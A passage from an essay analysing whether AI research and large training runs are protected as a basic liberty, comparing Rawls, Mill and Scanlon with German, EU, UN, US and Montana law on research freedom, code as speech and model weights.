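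Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have a stake in the outcome, each gave Castro's organisation more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, according to ITIF's *Our Supporters*. These donations are a reason to check his estimates, but they do not refute them. The donors also do not all agree with him, as Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause development.

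The summary of Castro's article also appeals to an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. That is a different kind of argument, because it could count against a ban even if the ban would do more good than harm. Without it, Castro's reasoning could support the ban if there were stronger evidence of danger and an enforceable agreement.

### Limits in the name of progress

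Kronfeldner (2021), in *The freedom we mean*, warns that a government can use progress as a reason to withdraw academic freedom as well as to grant it. An authoritarian regime can define progress to suit itself, then silence critics as obstacles to it or drive them into exile. Polanyi described an example from his own time, when Russian scientists came under great pressure to reject Mendel's genetics because it was supposedly incompatible with Marxism.

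She also questions whether discovery needs academic freedom as usually defined, which includes the freedom to choose one's topics and methods and to decide when to publish. She argues that creativity requires partial independence from other people's knowledge and from one's own earlier knowledge. The chemist August Kekulé said he realised benzene was a ring after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Historians doubt the story, but it illustrates how an idea can come to someone whose knowledge and effort were not enough to produce it. A chemist ordered by a ministry to work on benzene might have had the same dream. A government could therefore deny scientists most of their usual freedoms, still get some discoveries, and conclude that the freedoms were unnecessary.

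Kronfeldner bases academic freedom on independence of mind, which includes the freedom to criticise accepted views. Scientists need that freedom to dispute a government's idea of progress. A government that equated progress with staying ahead of China might forbid safety studies that delayed new models, and one that equated it with safety might forbid papers arguing that the dangers are exaggerated. Freedom to criticise would protect both kinds of work. It would give less protection to a researcher who wanted to train a larger model, unless she needed the model's results to make her criticism.

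## How constitutions and courts protect research

Rawls allowed that a list of basic liberties could start from a survey of democratic constitutions. Many European constitutions mention freedom of research, while the American one does not. But the wording matters less than the reasons for which a government may limit the freedom. If courts accept any public benefit as a reason, they treat research as an ordinary liberty, even if the constitution protects it in strong terms.

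### Texts that name research

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, reads: "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights lists similar provisions from across Europe in a collection titled *Article 13*. Poland's constitution guarantees everyone the freedom to do research and publish the results. Greece's requires the state to promote research as well as leave it free. Sweden's and Malta's constitutions promise less. Sweden's protects freedom of research "according to rules laid down in law", so parliament decides how much protection it gets, and Malta's directs the state to promote research without mentioning freedom.

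The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects research in a separate article, Article 13: "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." The Charter's official explanations, which guide courts but are not law, derive this right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. Nickel uses much the same reasoning to place freedom of inquiry under Rawls's list of basic liberties.

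The explanations add that people must exercise the right with regard to human dignity, and that governments may limit it for the reasons that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights accepts for limiting expression. Those reasons include national security, public safety, health, morals and the rights of others. A ban on dangerous training runs could qualify under public safety. A ban meant to protect economic growth would be harder to justify, because Article 10 does not list the country's economic well-being, which the Convention does accept as a reason for limiting privacy. A Rawlsian would object to including morals, because a majority that considered artificial minds sinful could use that reason to restrict research that threatened nobody's liberty.

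The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they carry out EU law. An EU compute cap would therefore have to satisfy Article 13, while a purely national cap might not have to. Courts have also had few chances to interpret the article. The EU's Court of Justice first did so in 2020, when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest. That case concerned a university's freedom to operate rather than any experiment.

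Some European politicians want more detailed protection. In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on the freedom of scientific research. In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to put that freedom into a European Research Area Act.

### Why German law resembles the priority of liberty

Germany's Basic Law protects research more firmly than opinion. Article 5(1) guarantees free expression, but Article 5(2) allows limits on it through general laws and through rules that protect young people and personal honour. Article 5(3), which protects research, comes after that clause and has no limitation clause of its own. German courts infer that parliament may limit research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life.

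Germany's constitutional protection of research resembles Rawls's rule that only a basic liberty can justify limiting another. A German government could not defend a ban on an experiment just by saying that the ban would make the country richer.

However, the German constitution protects many things that are not on Rawls's list. They include ownership of businesses, choice of occupation and, since 1994, the natural foundations of life, which Article 20a requires the state to protect for future generations. Parliament can also add to them. Until 2002 animal protection was not a constitutional aim of the state, so lawyers doubted that the government could stop an experiment for an animal's sake. Parliament then added animals to Article 20a. On Rawls's theory, by contrast, a legislature cannot create a reason for limiting a basic liberty simply by voting for it.

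Germany's Constitutional Court has defined science broadly since 1973, as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (2014) argues that the legal concept also needs an ethical dimension, including a commitment to unbiased truth. An AI company's study of why models deceive people could meet either standard, unless it was designed to reach a conclusion its sponsor had paid for.

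### The Genetic Engineering Act

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) applied this structure to a technology whose dangers scientists disputed. The government of Saxony-Anhalt, one of Germany's states, had challenged four parts of the federal Genetic Engineering Act:

- Definitions that extended the Act to the accidental results of authorised field trials. If pollen from a trial got into a neighbour's crop, the neighbour might need official approval to sell it.
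- A register of sites, partly open to the public on the internet. Scientists had to report a trial at least three working days before it began, and farmers had to report a planting three months ahead.
- A duty to take precautions when handling genetically modified products already approved for sale.
- A rule that made growers liable to their neighbours when modified material spread, even if they had done nothing wrong. Researchers had no exemption.

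Saxony-Anhalt argued that the threat of liability would make field trials very difficult or impossible for universities, and that the register would help vandals find the fields. The court upheld all four parts.

The judges held that freedom of research protects experimental work at universities, including the choice of questions and methods. They also accepted that liability can interfere with this freedom without prohibiting anything, since a botanist who may have to compensate a neighboring farm may choose a different experiment.

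The court then weighed the competing interests. In favour of research, it repeated an older principle that scholarship serves society best when it is free from considerations of usefulness and political expediency. This is an instrumental argument, although the court used it to interpret a constitutional right. The court added that field trials help people learn whether a plant is safe, and that a trial may need to study the plant's spread itself. Against research, it considered that an unapproved organism may be especially dangerous because nobody knows what it will do, and that it may be impossible to recall once it has spread.

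Much the same holds for a scientist who trains a large model to find out whether it is dangerous.

The court's treatment of uncertainty matters even more for AI. Its press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), explains that the legislature had "a particular duty of care" because scientists had not settled the long-term effects of genetic engineering. The judges also gave the legislature broad discretion, so uncertainty strengthened the case for the law. Castro's complaint that many of AI's gravest risks are speculative would do little to persuade a court that reasoned this way.

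But the Act did not ban genetic engineering, and one of its stated purposes was to promote research. The court emphasised that the duty to take precautions did not require absolute safety, a standard that might have amounted to a prohibition. It did not have to decide whether the same uncertainty would justify stopping the research altogether, as some proposals would do with AI research.

In Rawls's terms, the register and the precautions look like regulation, because scientists could still study what they liked. Strict liability is harder to classify, since a small laboratory might be unable to take the financial risk. The court's test also overlaps with Rawls's conditions for regulation. A German law must pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, and be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would clearly work as well. But German courts then also ask whether the burden is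 out of proportion to the benefit, which brings back much of the weighing that the priority of liberty was meant to prevent.

The judges accepted openness as a purpose in itself, because knowing where people release modified organisms helps the public form opinions and control the state. A government could defend a public register of large training runs on the same ground. The register would also serve the political argument for research freedom, as long as officials could not use it to single out scientists whose findings they disliked.

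### A treaty that allows limits for the general welfare

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, covers far more countries. Article 15(3) obliges states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and creative activity. The United States and China would lead the coalition in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues. China has ratified the Covenant and is bound by Article 15(3), but the United States has only signed it.

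The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the article in its *General comment No. 25* (2020). Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment is not binding, but it is the committee's fullest account of what the freedom includes. According to the committee, researchers should be able to choose their aims and methods, set up independent institutions, work with colleagues abroad, and refuse projects that offend their conscience. The committee also recognises ordinary people's right to take part in science, so the protection does not depend on having a university post.

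Research freedom is not absolute under the Covenant. Article 4 requires any limit to have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right, and promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". Rawls's priority rule excludes the general welfare as a reason for limiting a basic liberty. So although the Covenant calls research freedom "indispensable", it lets governments treat that freedom much as Rawls would treat a liberty that is not basic.

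The committee narrows this permission. Governments must choose the least restrictive measure that can reasonably achieve the aim, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. Any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification". The draft AI treaty's list of prohibited topics would have to meet that standard, while a rule about how to secure a laboratory would be easier to defend.

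General comment No. 25 also discusses the precautionary principle, which calls for action against unacceptable harm before the science is certain. Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life and harm that is serious and effectively irreversible. The committee admits that applying the principle to research itself is controversial, and thinks it applies more broadly to the uses of research. In disputed cases, it wants governments to publish the risks and let society decide, after open debate, whether they are acceptable. This gives some support to the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for public buy-in, though the committee would still require any resulting limit to satisfy Article 4.

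The committee's closest precedent for an AI treaty is its treatment of drug control. International conventions classify certain substances as harmful and without medical value, which obstructs research on them. The committee found that some of these classifications had too little scientific support. It gave the example of cannabis, which credible evidence suggests helps with certain epilepsies. It concluded that a prohibition on studying such substances limits the right to science and must meet the same conditions as any other limit, even though it comes from a treaty. It also said that states should revise the classifications regularly. An international office that classified AI topics as "controlled" or "prohibited" would face the same demand.

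The committee mentions AI by name and asks for international regulation, because separate national rules would leave gaps. It also asks for laws that make technology companies check how their products affect human rights. It doesn't propose stopping AI research.

### Is there an American right to experiment?

The US Constitution mentions science only in the clause that lets Congress grant copyrights and patents to promote its progress. Scientists who want constitutional protection usually have to rely on the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. The amendment plainly covers a published paper, but lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether it also covers the experiment behind the paper.

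Richard Delgado and David Millen made an early case for constitutional protection of scientific inquiry in *God, Galileo, and Government* (1978). They argued that the Constitution's framers valued science highly and that investigating an idea is closely connected to expressing it. Barry McDonald, who had already defended a First Amendment right to gather information, turned to research in 2005. On this approach, an experiment resembles a reporter's interview because both produce information that someone will later publish.

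James Weinstein takes a more cautious view in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* (2009). He distinguishes limits that threaten a fundamental individual right from limits that affect only society's interest in scientific progress. He would have courts examine the first kind rigorously and leave the second to elected legislatures. This resembles the distinction between a basic liberty and an instrumental good, and under it the usefulness of research cannot by itself give a scientist a constitutional right to do it.

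The Supreme Court has never decided whether there is a constitutional right to experiment, but *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) is an obstacle for those who defend one. The government had refused to let Louis Zemel visit Cuba to learn about conditions there. The Court held that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. Otherwise, it observed, people could claim a First Amendment right to walk into the White House to see how the country was run. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Court accepted that gathering news must have some protection, because freedom of the press would mean little without it, but it still required the reporters to testify before grand juries.

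In *Wynn v. Scott* (1978), a lower court found that medical researchers had no fundamental constitutional right to experiment on fetuses.

A legislature that capped AI training runs because it feared accidents could argue that it was regulating conduct, as it does when it regulates explosives. American courts usually uphold such laws if they have any rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A legislature that banned the same runs because it disliked what scientists might learn would have a weaker case. The political argument for research freedom also distinguishes bans on procedures from bans on findings.

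### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and authorised visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear policy. The government asked a federal court to block publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted even if a private citizen works it out independently.

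Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren nevertheless issued one against a magazine article on nuclear weapons. He accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage its freedom of speech, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, in which people would lose their lives and, with them, the right to publish.

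This reasoning is unusually close to Rawls's. The judge weighed free speech against people's lives, on which all their other liberties depend, rather than against the country's money or people's happiness. He also thought that citizens could debate nuclear policy without knowing the technical details. On the political argument, a dangerous design can be withheld for the same reason. Morland disagreed because he thought readers could not judge the case for secrecy until they saw how little it was protecting.

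The ruling is a weak precedent because it was a single trial judge's temporary order, and no higher court decided whether it was correct. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* then published the article.

The draft AI treaty would prohibit people from publishing methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI. An American government that adopted this rule could cite Judge Warren, but it would have to show that a particular paper threatened grave and direct harm. That is harder to show than it was for a bomb design, because a more efficient training method might help someone build a dangerous model years later, or it might only make a translation program cheaper.

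### Computer code as speech

In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software somewhat like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit, but officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts.

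*Bernstein* left open whether code is speech, though it is often cited as settling that it is. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could rule again.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government let him export a textbook chapter containing the code in print but not electronically. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

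*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much that second point can allow. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order barring the magazine from posting it or knowingly linking to it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did when run, regardless of the ideas it conveyed to a reader.

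Together, *Junger* and *Corley* give code more protection than a machine part but less than a pamphlet. A researcher who publishes a few hundred lines of training code to show colleagues how her method works has a good claim to protection under *Junger*. The government would reply, as in *Corley*, that it is restricting the code only because of what it can build.

### Model weights and licences

Model weights are harder to classify than source code because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them, because they mainly control what a machine does and people do not use them to communicate with one another.

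One reply is that scientists do learn from weights, though they need software to do it. Researchers who study how models work internally examine the weights directly, and published weights give them evidence that no written description could replace. But most people download weights to run the model. A court that followed *Corley* could accept the scientists' point and still let the government regulate the model's function.

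The US government has so far mostly avoided the hardest version of this question. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. When the department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls, the same kind of power that Bernstein and Junger challenged.

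A model's output is a separate legal matter from its weights. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if higher courts decide that it is, a law against training a model might regulate only the making of a machine that produces speech.

A licence requirement that covers speech may also need procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. The *Bernstein* panel drew on this case. If releasing weights counts as speech, a regulator with power to approve advanced models, as the MONITOR Act proposes, might need similar deadlines and judicial review. If releasing them counts only as supplying a product, Congress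 could use a system closer to drug approval, in which the company must prove that its product is safe.

### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to protect computing by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first to pass, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act requires government limits on the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

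Montana's Act sets a test close to the strictest that American courts apply to constitutional rights. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means could achieve. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centres. The American Legislative Exchange Council, in *Communications and Technology*, argues that a similar bill in New Hampshire would move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. Rawls already puts that burden on the government for every liberty, but for ordinary liberties he requires only a sufficient public reason, which is much less than Montana requires.

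The Act does not mention research, but its definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. A state cap on training compute would therefore restrict a scientist's use of these resources as much as a company's, and the scientist could demand that Montana prove the cap necessary. The Act would help her less if the state forbade her to teach a training method at a whiteboard, because it protects the use of tools but does not cover choosing research questions or publishing the answers.

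The Act's wording leaves other gaps. It protects computing only for "lawful purposes", and a state could ban a training run and then argue that the run no longer has a lawful purpose. If courts accepted that argument, a state could remove the Act's protection from any computing by banning it. The Act also describes the limits it covers as ones that infringe "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this as declaring that every limit on computing infringes those rights, or as covering only the limits that do.

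Montana's lawmakers derive the right partly from property, which weakens the Act as evidence that research is a basic liberty. Rawls does not count ownership of the means of production as a basic liberty, and a data centre is a means of production. The Act would also give a company that uses its chips to generate advertisements the same protection as a scientist who uses hers to study deception.

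It also binds only state and local government, so it cannot stop Congress from capping compute or the United States from joining a treaty. A later Montana legislature could repeal it.

Montana's bill has spread because ALEC, which drafts model legislation for states, offers a version of it. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes the two as essentially identical. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills and that one in Idaho had failed to get out of committee. New Hampshire's bill did not become law in 2026 and was sent to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

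Critics cited by Gizmodo warn that these laws could mainly benefit large companies by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. The breadth of the Montana Act lends some support to this concern. A law meant for researchers could have explicitly protected inquiry and publication without affecting zoning disputes over data centres.

### How much the law can prove

A hypothetical ban on large training runs, passed only to save jobs, shows how these laws differ. Rawls's rule forbids the ban if this kind of research is a basic liberty.

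| Law | Would saving jobs be a good enough reason? |
|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | Possibly, if the government could connect the jobs to a constitutional value such as occupational freedom |
| EU Charter, Article 13 | Doubtful, because the accepted reasons do not include the state of the economy |
| UN Covenant, Article 15(3) | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and nothing milder would work |
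| US First Amendment | Probably, if training is conduct; harder to justify if it is speech |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Doubtful for a state ban, but the Act would not affect a federal one |

None of these laws follows Rawls's rule exactly, though German law comes close in form. A defender of research freedom can fairly say that many democracies think research important enough to name alongside speech and conscience, but not that they limit it only to protect other basic liberties.

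The American Constitution does not mention freedom of scientific inquiry, but this is little evidence against counting it as a basic liberty. The Constitution does not mention freedom of association either, yet the Supreme Court has protected that freedom since the 1950s and Rawls counts it as basic. An explicit mention, as in Germany's Basic Law, doesn't prove much either. The Germans who wrote the Basic Law had recently seen the Nazis purge the universities and wanted to keep the state from dictating what scholars taught, so they were not deciding whether a private laboratory may run an experiment that could kill people outside it.

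Judges' willingness to accept limits on research does not necessarily show that they place a low value on research freedom. When the German court gave parliament broad discretion over genetic engineering, it may have been judging who was better placed to assess an uncertain danger, rather than how much that freedom is worth. A court can regard a liberty as basic and still doubt its own ability to predict what a new organism or AI model will do.

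## Whether training an AI model is thought, speech or conduct

A court can rule that a program is speech and still let the government regulate what the program does. A similar distinction matters to whether AI research is a basic liberty, because Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom of thought but not a general freedom to build things.

In a hypothetical project, four researchers think of a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual computation. They discuss it among themselves for a month and publish a paper. Then they test the method on a small model, use it to train a very large one, and put the weights on the internet for anyone to download.

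### Devising and discussing the method

While a cheaper training method exists only in researchers' heads and on their whiteboard, it is thought, and hardly anyone would ban it. People who consider research freedom a basic liberty say that the state has no business in what Mill called the inward domain. Those who defend research because citizens need independent knowledge may admit that voters don't need a cheaper way to train models. But they would not want officials to question researchers about their private ideas, because officials could then also question people who study the government. If research is valuable only for its results, the government has no harm to weigh until somebody uses the idea.

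The four researchers' month of discussion is speech, and because they chose to work together, it is also free association. But if the large training run is illegal and they begin to discuss where to hide the chips, they are planning a crime, and theories of free speech generally let the law punish conspiracy. A ban on a training run therefore also limits what researchers may say to one another, even if the law refers only to computers.

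Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions", and that even an opinion loses its immunity when expressing it amounts to "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who says so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

This exception does not fit the researchers' paper. Mill was worried about words that stir people up, but a page of equations does not start riots, and readers have months to think before they act on it. The paper is dangerous because it makes something easier for people who already want to do it.

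Scholars also disagree about how firmly Mill protected expression. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares Mill's view of speech with his view of trade. Speech and trade both affect other people, so society may regulate them, but it usually does better to leave them alone. On this reading, Mill could accept a ban on a paper that would do severe enough damage. Jacobson thinks Mill protected opinion absolutely, but anyone who agrees must still decide whether a training method is an opinion.

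### Publishing it

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon found a way to discuss such a paper without first deciding what kind of speech it is. *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) examines which reasons a government may give for limiting speech. Under his "Millian Principle", two kinds of harm "cannot be taken as part of a justification for legal restrictions" on expression: the harm people suffer by coming to believe something false, and the harm that follows when speech merely convinces people that some act is worth doing.

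Scanlon derived the principle from the limits of a state's authority. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they could not accept a state that claimed the power to decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that this makes free speech a limit on the laws a state may pass, rather than a right. It primarily protects readers, and it protects writers because readers need something to read.

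Speech that supplies the means to do harm is different. Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anybody can make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe as surely as from handing out the gas in spray cans. The recipe is speech, but it does its harm by giving people "the means to do what they wanted to do anyway".

A government therefore could not justify banning the researchers' paper by arguing that readers might wrongly conclude that large models are safe, or that the paper might persuade other laboratories to join a race. But it could argue that a terrorist group might use the method to train a model the group could not otherwise afford. That reason would be admissible, but it would not be enough by itself to justify a ban. A Rawlsian would also ask whether the danger threatens basic liberties, and someone who values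 research for its results would weigh the danger against the knowledge lost.

A training method is less dangerous than the inventor's recipe in most respects. It is useless without chips, data and skilled engineers, and nearly everyone who used it would be making something harmless, such as a translation program. But better methods reduce this difference because they require less computation. With this method, sixteen H100s could match the results of a 10^24-operation training run in about ten weeks instead of roughly two years. With enough papers like this, the equipment for a dangerous model might one day be nearly as easy to find as a kitchen.

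MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of teaching notes, questions whether giving people reasons to act can be separated from giving them the means. Somebody who tells a would-be robber that a certain bank has poor security gives her both a reason to choose that bank and some help in robbing it. The researchers' paper has the same double effect, even if readers learn only that a tenfold saving is possible. Voters learn that a compute cap may soon stop working, and rival engineers learn that the method is worth looking for.

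Scanlon can answer that the principle is about the government's reasons, so a paper with mixed effects is no problem as long as the government counts only the means of causing harm that the paper provides. This works in theory, but a government that dislikes a paper's conclusion can nearly always say that it is worried about the method, and a court may be unable to tell whether that is the real reason. Scanlon later gave up the strict form of the principle, partly because it seemed to rule out sensible laws on advertising.

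### Testing it on a small model

When the researchers run their method on a computer, they are acting as well as thinking or talking, but it is hard to say when thinking stops. A student can train a tiny neural network with pencil and paper by multiplying, adding and adjusting a few numbers. She does not stop thinking if she picks up a calculator or opens a laptop. The largest training runs use the same kind of arithmetic, although a person doing one operation per second would need about 30 million billion years to complete 10^24 of them.

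A government can object to what a large training run produces without objecting to arithmetic. A student doing arithmetic ends up with a page of numbers, while the large run produces a machine that may be able to break into computers. Opponents of compute caps could argue that a cap bans mathematics, but this is as bad an argument as saying that a law against shooting people bans moving one's finger.

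The small test produces nothing like that. It could hurt very few people, and the researchers and their readers need it to know whether the method works. None of the three positions gives a government much reason to ban it.

### Training the large model

Defenders of research have a better argument: experimental science cannot exist without conduct. A ban on mixing chemicals would end chemistry, and a ban on telescopes would have ended most of astronomy. If the law protects only thought and speech, a government can end almost any science by banning the conduct it requires.

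The argument goes further in AI because a large model does not exist until somebody trains it, whereas the stars an astronomer studies already exist. The same is true of much of chemistry. The French chemist Marcellin Berthelot said that chemistry creates its object, since chemists study many substances that do not occur in nature.

This shows that free inquiry requires some conduct to be free, but not that it requires any particular experiment to be. An engineer who wants to know how dams fail may not blow one up above a town, even if she would learn more from that than from any other test. She builds a scale model in a tank instead, which is not quite the same, but nobody thinks the government has suppressed hydraulics by forbidding the explosion.

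The comparison is not perfect. Engineers have well-tested rules for using what happens in a tank to predict what would happen in a valley, whereas AI researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have. A dam also stops being dangerous once it has burst, but someone can copy or steal a trained model after the study is over. Because the model is both the object of study and a working tool, a government cannot ban the tool without also banning the study.

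So a government that forbids the large training run is limiting inquiry as well as regulating machinery, and it must justify that limit. The justification has to be stronger if only the large model could answer the researchers' question.

### Releasing the weights

The paper is like the recipe in Scanlon's example, and the weights are like the spray can. Scanlon thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out either, so a government that wants to limit the release of dangerous weights does not have to prove that weights are not speech.

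Mill's discussion of the sale of poisons is closer to this case. He would not ban poisons just because murderers buy them, since people also need them for innocent purposes. He proposed warning labels and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the purpose. A government could similarly let the researchers share their weights only with registered scientists. This would let outsiders check the team's claims, which is what citizens mostly need. But a register would work less well for weights than for poisons, because a recipient could copy the weights and post them online.

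The table shows what each position implies about a ban on each step. In the third column, "unjust" means unjust unless the ban protects other basic liberties.

| Step | Kind of act | If research freedom is a basic liberty | If citizens need independent knowledge | If research is a means to useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devise the method | Thought | Unjust | Wrong, because officials would have to police thought | Pointless until somebody uses the idea |
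| Discuss it | Speech and association | Unjust, except for planning a crime | Hard to justify, because researchers correct one another | Costly, because discussion improves ideas |
| Publish it | Speech that may supply means | Unjust | The state may suppress a dangerous method, but not the finding | Fair if the danger outweighs the lost knowledge |
| Test it on a small model | Conduct that inquiry needs | Unjust if they cannot find out otherwise | Hard to justify, because others must be able to check the claim | Hard to justify, because the danger is tiny |
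| Train a very large model | Conduct that produces a tool | Unjust only if an important question has no other answer | Acceptable if independent teams can still find the answer | Fair if the danger outweighs the lost knowledge |
| Release the weights | Mostly supplying means | Mostly outside the liberty | Acceptable if outside scientists keep access | Fair if the danger outweighs the lost knowledge |

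### A liberty and its worth

Very few people could afford the large run. If they can't do it anyway, one might ask what freedom a cap takes from them.

Rawls distinguishes between a liberty and its worth. A liberty consists of rights that let people do certain things if they wish and forbid others to interfere. Its worth is how useful those rights are to a particular person. Poverty and ignorance lower the worth of a liberty without removing it. A doctoral student with one old graphics card and a company with 100,000 new chips are equally free to train a huge model, though this freedom is worth far more to the company. A cap on training takes the freedom from both, even if it makes no practical difference to the student.

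Rawls admits that the distinction between a liberty and its worth is only a definition and settles nothing by itself. He thinks unequal worth can be harmful, so he guarantees the fair value of the political liberties, but he does not extend that guarantee to the other liberties. Some people's religion requires pilgrimages to distant places, while others can worship at home. If the state paid for whatever each person's convictions required, citizens would soon be in conflict over the spending. For the same reason, a scientist whose questions need a billion dollars' worth of computing would have no greater claim on public money than a logician who needs only pencil and paper.

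The distinction also implies that, if training large models is part of a basic liberty, a government may not take that liberty from everyone just because most people cannot use it. This rules out defending compute caps on the ground that they only bring rich laboratories down to the level where everyone else already works. The government could instead tax the rich laboratories or buy chips for universities.

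A tax can amount to a ban. A poll tax leaves the poor with a legal right to vote if they pay, but few people would accept that it merely makes their vote worth less. Similarly, if a government taxed chips so heavily that nobody could afford a large training run, everyone would still have the legal right to do one, but the tax would restrict the liberty itself and not only its worth. A government that sets a price in order to stop people from using a liberty should have to justify the price as it would a prohibition.

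### Is a cap for everyone a regulation or a restriction?

A compute cap seems to resemble the chairman's rule that each speaker may talk for ten minutes, because it applies to everybody and ignores what a model is for. But it is a regulation only if it also leaves the central range of the liberty intact. A law against all printing would not meet that condition, even though it too would apply to everybody and ignore content.

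Unlike the chairman's rule, which gives everyone a turn, a cap bars everyone from training above the limit. If the problem were a shortage of chips or electricity, the obvious remedy would be a queue.

Rawls also describes basic liberties as self-limiting. People might like a right to speak in any public place at any time, but if everyone had it, nobody could use it effectively, so they accept rules about time and place. A defender of the cap could argue similarly that if everyone were free to train models of any size, a disaster might leave nobody free to do research. This may be a good reason for a cap, but the cap would still give up part of a liberty to save the rest. That makes it a restriction, and the government has to show that the danger is real.

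Whether a cap on the size of training runs restricts inquiry therefore depends on whether researchers can still investigate the important questions. If they can answer them with smaller or existing models, or can apply to do large runs in a supervised building, the cap only regulates how they work. If they can't answer some important question below the cap and nobody may exceed it, the cap restricts inquiry even though it doesn't mention a topic.

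The burden of a cap may also be uneven. Rawls points out that closing public places to political speeches could unduly burden poor groups who can't afford other outlets, even if the rule doesn't mention them. Similarly, a cap would not affect a logician's work but could end the career of someone who studies only the largest models.

### What a company can claim

The four researchers might well work for a company that would own the chips and the model. A company has no moral powers of its own, so any claim it makes must derive from someone else's.

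An AI company could base a claim to freedom of inquiry on the freedom of its members, as a church can with freedom of religion. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe rejected this comparison between businesses and voluntary associations after *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not ban political spending by corporations. In a passage quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he objects to treating a business as just another way for people to pursue "their common expressive aims". Managers spend other people's money on causes that those people never chose. This applies to research too, since someone whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company has not joined with others to study AI.

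The company has a stronger argument if it appeals to its readers' interests. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Citizens United* that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech, not speakers. Scanlon's principle has a similar result, because a reader who wants to make up her own mind can use a company's paper as well as a professor's. This argument lets a company claim protection for what it publishes, but not for a training run whose results it keeps to itself.

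Rawls thought corporate speech deserved less protection. In *First National Bank v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for banks and corporations to spend money on most referendums that did not materially affect their business. Rawls found the decision "profoundly dismaying" and sympathised with Justice Byron White, who argued in dissent that such laws promote free political discussion by preventing corporate domination. On this view, a state could limit what an AI company spends on a referendum about compute caps, but the company's employees could still campaign as citizens.

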